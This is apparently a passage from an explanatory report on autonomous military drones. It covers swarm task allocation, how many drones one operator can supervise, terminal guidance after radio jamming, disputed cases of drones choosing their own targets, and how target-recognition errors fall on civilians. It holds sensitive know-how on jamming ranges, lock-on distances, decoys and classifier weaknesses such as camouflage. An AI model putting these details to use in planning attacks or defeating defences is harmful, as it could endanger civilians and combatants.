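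An internal memo of 30 November, which Vincent (2026) obtained and described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, set the next deadlines. The team is to confer with Congress about the new powers by the end of December and have a commander's name ready for the president by 7 January 2027. If Congress doesn't legislate, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo.

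Accounts differ on how much the Pentagon can do without Congress. Vincent reports that a new combatant command needs authorization in law, but the National Law Review points to an existing statute that lets the president create one and notify Congress within 60 days. It also cites the example of Space Command, which Donald Trump re-established in 2019. The National Law Review's account is more specific and probably right about creating the command, but the Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special budget and buying powers may need a new law. The Senate's draft defense policy bill includes a similar command, but the House's does not. By December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for the command as weak. Myers (2026) noted in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's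 new autonomous command* that the start-up money was also to come from the reconciliation bill.

In January, the Congressional Research Service asked lawmakers how many people it would take to operate thousands of uncrewed systems. The answer depends first on how much of the coordination can be left to software.

### How a group of drones divides its work

The Congressional Research Service uses "swarming" only for uncrewed systems that coordinate autonomously with one another to accomplish a mission, so a hundred drones that each fly a preplanned route are not a swarm. It expects swarming to require further advances in AI, communications or both.

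In such a group the operator sets a goal and limits. They might order the drones to search a valley for missile launchers, stay west of the river and return within forty minutes. Software splits the goal into tasks, such as searching one strip of ground. The drones share what they sense, mostly as short messages (position, remaining battery, and the type and location of anything detected) instead of video, to save radio capacity. Software must also work out whether two reports from different angles describe one launcher or two. If it gets this wrong, the group may use two munitions on one vehicle or overlook a vehicle.

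Next, a person or software has to assign the tasks. With a *central planner*, one computer collects the state of every drone and searches for the best overall assignment. With *bidding*, each drone calculates, for instance, how much flight time a task would take and reports that figure as its bid. The drone with the lowest bid takes the task.

An auction and a central planner can assign targets differently. Suppose drone A can reach launcher X in four minutes and launcher Y in five, while drone B needs five minutes for X and ten for Y. In a simple auction, A wins X with the lowest bid, B is left with Y, and the total flight time is fourteen minutes. A central planner would send A to Y and B to X, for a total of ten. However, the planner needs contact with every drone, and the group loses its coordination if the planner fails.

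Engineers have therefore worked on auctions that need no auctioneer. In *Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation*, Choi, Brunet and How (2009) had each vehicle list the tasks it would bid on, compare bids with its neighbours, and give up any task for which another vehicle had a better bid. The vehicles repeat this until no two claim the same task. The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions about how tasks are scored, the resulting assignment is worth at least half as much as the best possible one. This guaranteed minimum is modest, but the typical result is better.

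With either method, the operator may approve an attack on a launcher without knowing which drone will carry it out or from which direction. The direction matters if there is a house behind the launcher. The operator can restrict it in advance, but only if they have thought of the house.

Drone groups that can do all of this in combat are still some way off. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst and former adviser to the Ukrainian government, said at the end of November that technology for drones that need little or no human intervention had not yet lived up to its promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

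### What the operator approves

If a company advertises that one person can control a hundred drones, the claim means little until we know what that person has to approve.

Approving *each target* demands the most of the operator. A drone finds a possible launcher, the operator looks at the image and the surroundings, and the drone attacks only if the operator agrees. The operator can notice that the "launcher" is a crane, or that people are standing next to it. The operator's work grows with the number of objects the drones find, including those that turn out not to be targets.

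An operator may instead approve a *class of target*, such as any launcher of a particular model. One decision then covers every launcher of that model the group finds. The operator has to judge whether only the enemy uses that model and whether the software recognizes it reliably. The operator doesn't look at each vehicle before the attack, and a launcher that friendly forces have captured would also fit the description.

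Third, the operator can approve an *area and time window*, for example a stretch of sea for the next twenty minutes, within which the drones may attack whatever the software classes as hostile. As with the Harpy, the operator has to judge in advance who and what will be inside the area.

In practice, orders usually specify a class of target together with an area and a time, which is much safer than specifying only the class or only the area and time. A weapon used this way still counts as autonomous under Directive 3000.09. What the operator approves also determines how many drones one person can handle.

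### The fan-out estimate

Researchers on human-robot interaction call that number *fan-out*. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long the operator then needs to get it working properly again. The estimate is:

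number of drones = neglect time / interaction time + 1

While one drone works unattended, the operator can attend to others. The number of others is the neglect time divided by the time each one needs, and the "+ 1" counts the drone the operator has just finished with. If each drone can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, the operator can attend to six others in the meantime, which makes seven in all.

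Now suppose that each drone needs 60 seconds because the operator has to check a target. The formula gives 90 / 60 + 1 = 2.5, so the operator can manage two of the same aircraft. Better autopilots lengthen the neglect time, but they don't shorten the time a person needs to decide whether a vehicle is military.

In *Validating Human-Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured the two times by giving operators a second task to do whenever a robot didn't need their attention. They used the results to predict how teams of robots would perform, assuming that the robots work independently of one another. Drones on the same mission rarely work independently. A convoy that comes into view may set off five alerts within seconds, and jamming can hit the whole group at once.

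The formula also leaves the operator no spare time. Seven drones at 15 seconds each take up all 105 seconds of the cycle, and no two drones can need help at once. If three drones each find a target at the same moment and each check takes a minute, the operator doesn't look at the third target for two minutes. By then a target vehicle may have driven off, or a bus may have stopped beside it.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) included waiting time when estimating how many drones one operator can control. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to recall what this drone was doing, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In a simulation, including these delays lowered the predicted number of drones by up to 67 per cent, and the largest share of the delay came from operators who had lost track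 of the situation. Even where the software acted by itself unless the operator objected, the predicted number fell by 36 per cent. Fan-out leaves out these delays, so it is best read as an upper limit.

### Experiments with several drones per operator

Laboratory results vary widely, mostly because the tasks differ. At the low end, *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Dixon, Wickens and Chang, 2005) tested 36 licensed pilots as they flew one or two simulated drones, searched for targets and monitored the aircraft's systems. An autopilot and spoken alerts both improved their performance, but only the autopilot helped them search for targets.

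Operators can supervise more vehicles when the vehicles fly themselves. Cummings and Guerlain (2007), in *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to targets that appeared at short notice. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. Performance and situational awareness dropped markedly at 16. Performance also began to suffer once a person was busy more than about 70 per cent of the time.

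That threshold lowers the practical limit in the worked example from seven drones to four. Four drones at 15 seconds each keep the operator busy for 57 per cent of the cycle, and a fifth raises that to 71 per cent. If each drone needs a minute of target checking, two take up 80 per cent of the operator's time, so the limit is one. The 70 per cent figure comes from a single missile task and may not apply exactly here, but some margin of this kind is surely necessary.

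More capable software can also create work. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) studied people supervising vehicles that divided tasks among themselves. When the software proposed new plans for the operators to consider too often, their workload rose and the vehicles performed worse as a team. Operators who ignored the proposals and kept imposing their own plans did worst, which suggests that part of the skill is knowing when not to intervene.

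The largest numbers of robots per operator come from OFFSET, an American research program run by DARPA, in which one commander directed more than a hundred small air and ground robots around a mock town. *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) estimated the commander's workload from body sensors. The workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but only for a few minutes at a time, and the commander completed the missions. The commander gave orders to groups, such as to surround a building, so the effort did not grow in proportion to the number of robots. But printed markers stood in for many of the objects the robots had to find, so the commander did not have to judge whether those objects were legitimate targets.

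Flying drones as a group doesn't reduce the work of checking targets. If each of a hundred drones finds one possible target every half hour and each check takes a minute, they create 200 minutes of checking every hour. With the 70 per cent threshold, that is work for five people. Defense One's commentary calls human approval a "mathematical impossibility" with thousands of drones. This is true of one operator who has to check everything, but a team could do it if possible targets were rare enough or the software filtered them well. That would mean more staff or slower attacks. Relying on the filter is also a risk, because people tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it adequately.

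Evidence on fighter pilots with uncrewed wingmen is thinner, and most of it comes from demonstrations. In 2007 the British company QinetiQ had a Tornado jet pilot direct three simulated drones and an airliner modified to act as a drone in a mock ground attack. In 2020 Boeing and the US Navy used one EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare jet, to control two others on 21 demonstration missions over four flights. Both trials showed that a fast-jet crew can pass orders to two to four aircraft. Neither announcement included workload scores or error rates, so they don't show how well the crews flew and fought while giving those orders.

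In 2023, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall assumed two Collaborative Combat Aircraft per fighter for planning purposes. Based on the fan-out estimate, that ratio looks sensible for routine orders but doubtful for attacks. A pilot who can spare half of their attention could direct three drones if each needs 15 seconds of attention after every 90 seconds without it. If each drone instead needs a minute of target checking, the same pilot could direct one.

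## How drones strike after losing their radio link

Both armies in Ukraine jam radio links heavily, so operators often can't reach their drones over the front line. Estimates of how many drones one person can direct assume a working radio link to each drone. Developers on both sides have responded to the jamming by having software on board the drone carry out the last part of an attack.

### Why jamming makes onboard software attractive

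A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator, who sends steering commands back. A jammer broadcasts a strong signal on the same frequencies and drowns out these transmissions. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, describes two Russian methods. Portable jammers protect valuable equipment within roughly 200 to 300 metres, and larger installations disrupt links over much wider areas. A portable jammer cuts the link in the last seconds of the attack, when a manually flown drone most needs steering.

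Besides enemy jamming, operators have to deal with hills and buildings that block radio signals. Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded Ukraine's drone forces, said that Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones too. Even a working link can lag by two or three seconds. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so an operator steering by hand aims that far behind it.

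A drone can also avoid jamming by trailing a hair-thin optical fibre, which carries video and commands that jammers cannot disrupt. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, June 2025) reports that both armies had trouble with machine-learning drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to producing fibre-optic ones in quantity. The fibre keeps a person in control until impact. However, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) notes that it adds weight, reduces the size of the warhead and shortens flights. Armies that choose autonomy over fibre are therefore partly giving up human control for greater range and explosive power.

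### How terminal guidance works

With terminal guidance, the operator still flies the drone to the area, searches on video and picks the target. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, showed CSIS how control then passes to the software. A pilot found a moving truck in a magnified part of the picture and flipped a switch. A red square appeared around the truck, and the software took over the flying.

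From then on, the software compares each new camera image with earlier ones to find the marked object and steers the drone towards it. The camera and computer are on the drone, so the attack continues if the link fails.

By flipping the switch, the operator decides that this object is a valid target and that the surroundings are acceptable for a strike. Both judgments apply only to that moment, and they may rest on a poor picture, because many of these drones use analogue video, which is cheap and reliable but has low resolution.

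The tracking software doesn't need to recognise what it is following. Bondar gives the example of the Molniya, a cheap Russian fixed-wing attack drone, which homes in on a moving object that stands out from its background, without classifying it as a tank or a van. If the operator marks an ambulance by mistake, the drone will follow it just as well.

Operators can sometimes keep controlling the drone after marking the target. The VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, lets the pilot make small corrections after the lock for as long as the link holds, according to CSIS. Ukrainian practice also allows operators to override autonomous functions. Control ends when the link is lost, which may happen at the moment of the lock, a few seconds before impact or not at all. In each case the drone counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09, because the operator chose the target.

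### The interval without human control

The longest possible interval without control runs from the lock to the impact:

time = distance to the target / closing speed

A drone flying at 25 metres a second takes 40 seconds to reach a stationary target 1 kilometre away. If the radio link fails just as the drone locks on at that distance, the operator cannot call off the strike during those 40 seconds. If a portable jammer beside the target cuts the link only when the drone comes within 300 metres, the operator cannot call off the strike during the last 12 seconds.

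The table applies the same speed to several reported distances. According to CSIS, onboard software could at first recognise targets from 300 metres, later averaged 1 kilometre in combat, and could reach at most 2 kilometres in good conditions. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) gives 500 metres for the Lupynis, a drone made by The Fourth Law. The last two columns show how far a bystander could travel before impact.

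| Distance at lock | Time to impact | Person walking (5 km/h) | Car (50 km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m | 12 s | 17 m | 170 m |
| 500 m | 20 s | 28 m | 280 m |
| 1 km | 40 s | 56 m | 560 m |
| 2 km | 80 s | 110 m | 1,100 m |

A civilian car that was half a kilometre away when the operator checked the surroundings can therefore be next to the target when the drone arrives. The operator may see the car approaching in the last frames of video but have no way to act. A simple tracker keeps steering the drone towards the marked object regardless of who is nearby.

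The tracker can also switch to the wrong object if smoke, a tree or a similar vehicle briefly hides the target, because the best match in the next image may be something else. The Institute for the Study of War describes footage from January 2024 in which a Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, locked on to an armoured vehicle, turned away at the last minute and hit a pile of debris. In a village, the same error could lead the drone to a house.

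Surrender is the hardest change to deal with. The law of armed conflict forbids attacking a soldier who has clearly shown an intention to surrender. CSIS quotes a Russian prisoner who said he saw only drones on the battlefield and no Ukrainian soldiers until he gave himself up. The drone's camera may be the only way for such a soldier to show anyone that he is surrendering, and no one sees the video if the link has failed.

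An interval without control is not new in war. An artillery shell can't be called back either, and at long range it may fly for a minute or more. But a shell lands near where the crew aimed it, while a guided drone follows its target and may strike far from where the operator marked it. Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres a second is 1 kilometre behind a truck when the operator marks it, and the truck drives straight away at 10 metres a second. The drone needs about 67 seconds to catch up, and by then the truck has moved about 670 metres, possibly from an open field into a village street.

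Crews can shorten the time between lock-on and impact by locking on later. Against a portable jammer with a radius of 300 metres, a lock at 400 or 500 metres is enough in principle. A lock at 2 kilometres makes sense against a larger jammer or when a hill will block the signal, but the time to impact is then four times as long as from 500 metres. The operator's choice of distance therefore also affects the risk to civilians.

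Developers could also program the drone to break off the attack when the match between images becomes poor. This would help when the tracker is losing its target, but not when a civilian walks up to a target that is in plain view. A drone that breaks off its attack still has to come down somewhere with a live warhead.

### What Ukrainian and Russian forces use

A March 2025 CSIS study found that AI had made Ukrainian drones only partly autonomous. It helped with navigation, target recognition and the final approach, while people still made the decision to attack. The study drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, equal to about half a per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

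Use has grown since then, though the public evidence is mostly testimony. In August 2026, Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with Ukraine's 413th drone regiment, described increasing use of drones that can finish a mission after jamming cuts the link, according to 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). NPR reported in October that dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis. NPR's reporters visited a test team near Kyiv, but the manufacturer has an interest in describing its product as popular.

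A long-range drone can be more autonomous en route than in its final approach. The Ukrainian Lyutyi, which has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself. CSIS, relying partly on one of the drone's operators, reports that people do most of the steering in the final approach. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how operators stay in contact with the drone over such distances.

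Terminal guidance is now common on Russian drones. Bondar writes that all mass-produced versions of the Molniya now include basic AI functions, and cites reports of about 2,200 launches of one version, the Molniya-2, in September 2025, compared with roughly 400 for the Lancet. Nobody has published how many of those attacks the software completed without a radio link. Her study uses open sources, including more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and checks them against interviews with Ukrainian soldiers.

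The Lancet shows why such checks are necessary. Its maker, ZALA Aero, has credited it with hits on fast-moving targets, including a Ukrainian naval drone. An operator said in a Russian interview that an AI aid "takes over and does the job" in the final approach. But Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of the naval drone strike told CSIS that the flight path looked more like a person was steering. Footage of a hit can rarely show whether a person or software was in control, because a good pilot and good software may produce much the same dive.

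Jamming is becoming less useful against such drones, so defenders have more reason to deceive the drones' cameras. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses dummy targets as one defence. Both armies already use inflatable tanks and false artillery positions, which fool people as well as software.

### Reported hit rates

The most widely repeated figures come from Bondar's March 2025 study. She reported that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent, so crews could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Breaking Defense repeated the percentages when the study appeared but added no measurement of its own.

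| Kind of attack | Reported success |
|---|---|
| Small first-person-view drones, typical missions | 10–15% |
| The same drones with highly skilled operators | 30–50% |
| Drones without autonomous navigation, general estimate | 10–20% |
| Drones with autonomous navigation | 70–80% |

Ukrainian operators supplied the first two figures in interviews. Several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on the last two, which makes them more credible than one company's marketing. A large improvement is also plausible because jamming defeats so many drones. However, some interviewees make or sell the technology, and the study does not report how many flights any of the percentages are based on.

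The size of the improvement depends on the comparison. Bondar writes that guided strikes are three to four times as likely to succeed, which matches the top of the unguided range (80 / 20 = 4). The factor would be as high as eight against the bottom of that range, and between about 1.4 and 2.7 against highly skilled operators. The software may therefore help novices much more than experts, which fits the reports that soldiers can learn to use it in a day or less, though they can hardly learn to judge targets in that time.

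The success rate also depends on which flights it includes. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones and loses 50 on the way to jamming, bad weather or faults. The other 50 lock on to targets, and 40 hit. The success rate is 80 per cent if it includes only the drones that locked on, but 40 per cent if it includes every launch. Published figures for drones with and without guidance can differ greatly for this reason alone, and the study doesn't define where its count begins.

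The figures on drones per target don't resolve this, because they may only restate the success rates. A crew with a 75 per cent success rate needs an average of 1.3 drones per hit (1 / 0.75), and a crew with a 12 per cent rate needs 8.3. These averages match the reported "one or two" and "eight or nine".

A controlled test would have the same crews attack similar targets under the same jamming, with the guidance switched on in randomly chosen drones. In combat, commanders may give the better drones to better crews, or save them for targets that are easier to lock on to. The CSIS study also uses a loose standard for success. Operators expected to hit within a "reasonable impact radius", so a drone would probably hit a tank or trench, but not necessarily at its weakest point.

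These percentages don't measure whether the targets were lawful. A drone that follows and destroys a car marked as a target by mistake counts as a success. The figures also don't record where the other 20 to 30 per cent of guided drones came down.

### Drones that search for a target themselves

In all of these attacks, a person first sees the target. A drone that searches for its own target skips that step and, like the Harpy, is an autonomous weapon system under the directive.

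In practice, there can be little difference between a drone that continues an operator's attack and one that chooses its own target. If the software loses sight of a marked truck behind some trees and finds it again, the drone is still attacking the truck the operator chose. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described an operator guiding a drone to an area, where it searches for and identifies a target if contact fails. The operator has then chosen only the area. The expert considered full autonomy too risky because an error during a long flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

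Ukrainian companies are openly working towards drones that search for targets on their own. ZIR System told CSIS that it aimed for drones that fly, detect and attack independently. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the founder of The Fourth Law, told NPR that software like his company's can let a drone "choose a target autonomously". These statements describe what the technology allows and don't show that units use it that way. A programmer in Ukraine's National Guard, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, said current systems had "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and terminal guidance, but were not fully independent.

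The strongest public evidence of a drone that searches for targets by itself in the war in Ukraine concerns the Russian V2U. Ukraine's military intelligence described it on 9 June 2025, and *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency's claim that the drone can "autonomously search for and select targets using artificial intelligence". The agency belongs to one side in the war, and *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (Long War Journal, 2025) added the caution "if these reports are true".

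Evidence from recovered drones has since strengthened the claim. According to Bondar, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 carried mobile-network modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those intercepted in October and November had a computer that could run image-recognition software, but no modem or other means of outside communication. She concluded that Russia had "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system in combat.

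Software likely chose the targets of the V2U drones that had no modem. The missing modem is good evidence that nobody could steer or stop those drones after launch, but it is weaker evidence that software chose the targets, because a drone without a radio can also fly to coordinates entered beforehand. The onboard computer and reports of a trained recognition program make it more probable that the drones searched for targets themselves, but the public accounts include no flight log showing a V2U selecting a target.

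In the best-known incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. Bondar treats this as a sign that the group selected its targets autonomously. But the drones recovered in the following two months still had modems, so an operator may have redirected the group. Bondar also suggests that the drones keep together by recognising markings on one another's wings, but acknowledges that this is an inference. Press reports collected in the OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) describe injuries at a market.

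Even if the V2U works as described, recognising targets would be difficult. Armoured vehicles look different from most other things on a road, but Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* points out that both armies also travel in civilian vehicles.

### The disputed Kargu-2 attack in Libya

Claims that a drone had attacked people on its own predate the full-scale war in Ukraine. In March 2021, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described fighting near Tripoli a year earlier, in which forces of the Turkish-backed government drove back troops loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" supply convoys and retreating troops. It named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, as an example of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved, and said these weapons were programmed to attack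 targets without needing a data link to an operator. The passage appears in the International Committee of the Red Cross's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

The panel's words do not establish that a machine chose to attack people, although many news outlets took them as describing the first such case. The sentence about the attacks lists remotely piloted drones, autonomous weapons and other loitering munitions together, without specifying which of them hit whom. "Remotely engaged" suggests that an operator may have been involved. The phrase about programming describes what the weapons could do, not what they did that day. The panel also gave no details of any deaths, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time without being instructed*. The Lieber Institute's legal analysis, *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone*, refers only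 to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

STM, which makes the Kargu, denied that the drone could carry out autonomous strikes, Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. This seems to conflict with the company's description of the Kargu, which had mentioned machine learning that classifies objects "to select and engage targets". Both could be accurate if the software proposes targets and an operator approves them. Data from the drones, such as a record of their operating mode and any commands they received, could settle the matter, but no such record has become public.

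## How machines recognise targets and how their errors add up

A drone that searches for its own target depends on recognition software to tell a tank from a tractor, and so does an operator who approves targets from a software-generated list. In most places nearly all vehicles are civilian, so software with a small error rate can still flag more civilian vehicles than military ones as targets.

### From image to alert

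Recognition starts with an image from a sensor. A daylight camera records reflected light, and an infrared camera records heat. A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out radio pulses as it moves and builds a picture of the ground from the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud.

The software then has two jobs, according to the review *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025). *Detection* finds the parts of the image that may contain a target, and *classification* decides what each one is. A mistake in either job can leave a target unrecognised. If the detector finds 95 per cent of the military vehicles in an area and the classifier labels 90 per cent of those correctly, the system recognises 85.5 per cent of the vehicles (0.95 × 0.90).

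Each label comes with a *confidence score*, usually between 0 and 1, which reflects how well the image fits patterns the software learned from its training images. A score of 0.9 means a 90 per cent chance that the label is right only if labels with that score are right nine times out of ten, and somebody has to check this under the conditions of the mission.

Somebody also has to set a *threshold*. The software ignores objects that score below it and raises an alert for the rest. An alert can start the attack in an autonomous weapon, but in a semi-autonomous system it goes to a person. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a semi-autonomous system used in a 2020 exercise at an army base in North Carolina. A program from Project Maven, the Pentagon's effort to have AI interpret drone and satellite footage, scanned satellite images and proposed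 a decommissioned tank as a target. Once soldiers had confirmed the choice, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

### What the threshold trades away

*Sensitivity* is the share of real targets that the software flags, and *specificity* is the share of other objects that it ignores. A lower threshold raises sensitivity because more blurred or half-hidden tanks score high enough to be flagged. But more tractors and lorries do too, so specificity falls. A higher threshold has the opposite effect.

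The table shows this for an imaginary detector that examines 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military. Precision is the share of flagged vehicles that are military.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Military vehicles missed | False positives | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 85% | 0 | 147 | 12% |
| Medium | 95% | 95% | 1 | 49 | 28% |
| High | 80% | 99% | 4 | 10 | 62% |
| Very high | 50% | 99.9% | 10 | 1 | 91% |

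The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert. An analyst looking for missile launchers in satellite images might accept 147 false positives, because each takes seconds to dismiss and a missed launcher could be disastrous. If a munition attacks whatever it flags, ten false positives could mean ten attacks on civilian vehicles, so whoever sets its threshold is also deciding how much risk civilians will bear.

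### Why most alerts can be false

Precision depends on how common real targets are as well as on the software:

precision = (sensitivity × share of real targets) / (sensitivity × share of real targets + (1 − specificity) × (1 − share of real targets))

Precision is the share of the software's alerts that are real targets rather than false positives. At the medium threshold, the software flags 19 of the 20 military vehicles (0.95 × 20) and 49 of the 980 others (0.05 × 980). Only 19 of the 68 alerts are real, so precision is 28 per cent, even though the software classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly.

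If specificity rose to 99 per cent and sensitivity stayed at 95 per cent, there would be about 10 false positives and precision would be about 66 per cent. This would take a better detector or a better image, because raising the threshold would also lower sensitivity.

The share of vehicles that are real targets matters just as much. Suppose the original software, with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity, watches a military assembly area where half of the 1,000 vehicles are military. It flags 475 real targets and 25 other vehicles, so its precision is 95 per cent. A manufacturer could honestly report that figure from a test range with a similar mix of vehicles, but the same software would have a precision of 28 per cent over an ordinary road.

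Suppose a person then checks all 68 alerts from the road and rejects 80 per cent of the false positives and, by mistake, 5 per cent of the real targets. About 18 real targets and 10 false positives remain. The check more than doubles the precision, to about 65 per cent, but about one in three approved targets is still false.

The calculation assumes that the person and the software make independent errors, so that the person rejects the software's false positives as reliably as any other civilian vehicle. That is optimistic, because all 49 of those vehicles looked military to the software. A crane truck with its boom lowered can resemble a self-propelled gun in a blurred picture, and the person sees the same picture. If half of the false positives are hard cases of this kind, and the person rejects only 20 per cent of those, about 25 false positives remain and precision is 42 per cent. People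 also tend to accept a machine's advice, which would lower precision further.

Requiring the software to flag a vehicle in two images before raising an alert would cut the false positives from 49 to about 2 and raise precision to 88 per cent, if the errors in the two images were independent. Two video frames taken a second apart show nearly the same picture, so whatever caused the first mistake will usually cause the second. An image from a different sensor or from another side is a much better check.

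### Failure outside the training conditions

The software's sensitivity and specificity are fixed in the worked example, but in practice they depend on how closely the new images resemble the training images.

The best-known example is a US Air Force test disclosed in December 2021. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described it in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had worked well on data from a sensor viewing a single surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, its accuracy was "maybe about 25 percent", but its confidence was about 90 per cent.

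Simpson blamed the training data, and he was more worried by the system's confidence than by its accuracy. A confidence threshold protects people only if wrong labels tend to get low scores. If wrong labels score around 0.9, a threshold of 0.8 lets them through, and an operator who sees the score has a reason to trust them. Simpson's account doesn't establish the cause, because the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. He also gave only rough figures and didn't say how many images they were based on.

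According to Bloomberg figures from 2024, relayed by the news platform Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank in various kinds of imagery 84 per cent of the time. Project Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. There is no matching figure for soldiers in snow, so the gap between people and software in bad weather is unknown.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer software has the same weakness. The table compares results under familiar conditions with results under new ones. Some of the scores are *mean average precision* (mAP), which combines precision and sensitivity across all thresholds and runs from 0 to 100. To score well, the software must also draw an accurate box around each object. A score of 50 therefore doesn't mean the software finds half of the vehicles.

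The radar results come from *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026). Two other studies come largely from TNO, a Dutch research institute that works for the defence ministry. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) used infrared images from drones. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of military vehicles.

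| Images | What changed | Familiar conditions | New conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar, 40 vehicle types | Scene | 96.8% correct | 22.8% correct | Shaya |
| Radar, 40 vehicle types | Viewing angle, by 15° / 30° / 45° | 83–89% correct | 57% / 39% / 26% correct | Shaya |
| Infrared, from drones | Another dataset with a similar view | 63.3 mAP | 50.8 mAP | Eker and colleagues |
| Infrared, from drones | A dataset from much lower flights | 63.3 mAP | 25.6 mAP | Eker and colleagues |
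| Photographs, from the ground | Camouflage | 86.6 mAP | 56.8 mAP | Stein and colleagues |

Shaya found part of the reason why accuracy fell so much when the scene changed. When he blanked out the vehicle in each radar image and trained a program on the background alone, it named the right vehicle 63 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing. Particular vehicles tended to appear against particular backgrounds in the data, much as in the example of the huskies and wolves in the snow. The background then caused errors in new scenes, and hiding most of it raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, which leaves most of the failure unexplained.

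The program also could not answer "unknown". In one experiment, Shaya gave it example images of 30 vehicle types from the angle he would test, and of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. It identified those ten types correctly only 9 per cent of the time and mislabelled nearly 90 per cent of their images as one of the other 30. He calls such errors confident but reports no confidence scores. An armed force may have many images of enemy tanks from above but few of local farm machinery. If software trained on those images fails in the same way, it will tend to identify farm machinery as tanks.

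His remedy takes little extra work because the angle of each image is already available. The system can find the nearest angle in its library for each type of vehicle and send the image to an analyst if the two angles are far apart. These results have limited application to weapons, because the experiments come from a single-author preprint, the 40 types were all civilian, and naming the exact model is harder than telling a tank from a van.

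The task in the infrared study was easier because the software only had to find vehicles of any kind. The images from lower flights caused the larger drop, although vehicles look bigger from 5 to 20 metres than from the 80 to 120 metres typical of the training data. A closer view doesn't help if the software has learned what vehicles look like from far away. When Eker and colleagues added real infrared images from the new datasets to the training, the scores rose from 50.8 to 67.5 and from 25.6 to 52.3. Local training data can therefore reverse much of the drop if someone can collect and label it before the mission. Artificial infrared images made from ordinary colour photographs recovered part of the loss.

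Branches and netting hid the outlines that Stein and colleagues' detector relied on. The photographs were close-ups, so the vehicles were still easy to find, but the software confused one type with another. The seven types in the camouflage test included the Russian T-90, used by Russian forces, and the German Leopard 2, used by Ukrainian forces, so confusing the two could lead to friendly fire in that war. Training on images with artificial camouflage raised the score from 56.8 to 69.9 without worsening results on vehicles in the open.

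Operational footage is messier than any of these datasets. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) tested a general-purpose image model on 289 pictures of vehicles from three videos filmed in Ukraine. The model had to identify each vehicle's function, such as military truck or self-propelled artillery. It was right 81 per cent of the time on one video, 88 per cent on another and 45 per cent on the third, which had poor image quality. An average over the three would hide how badly the model did on the third.

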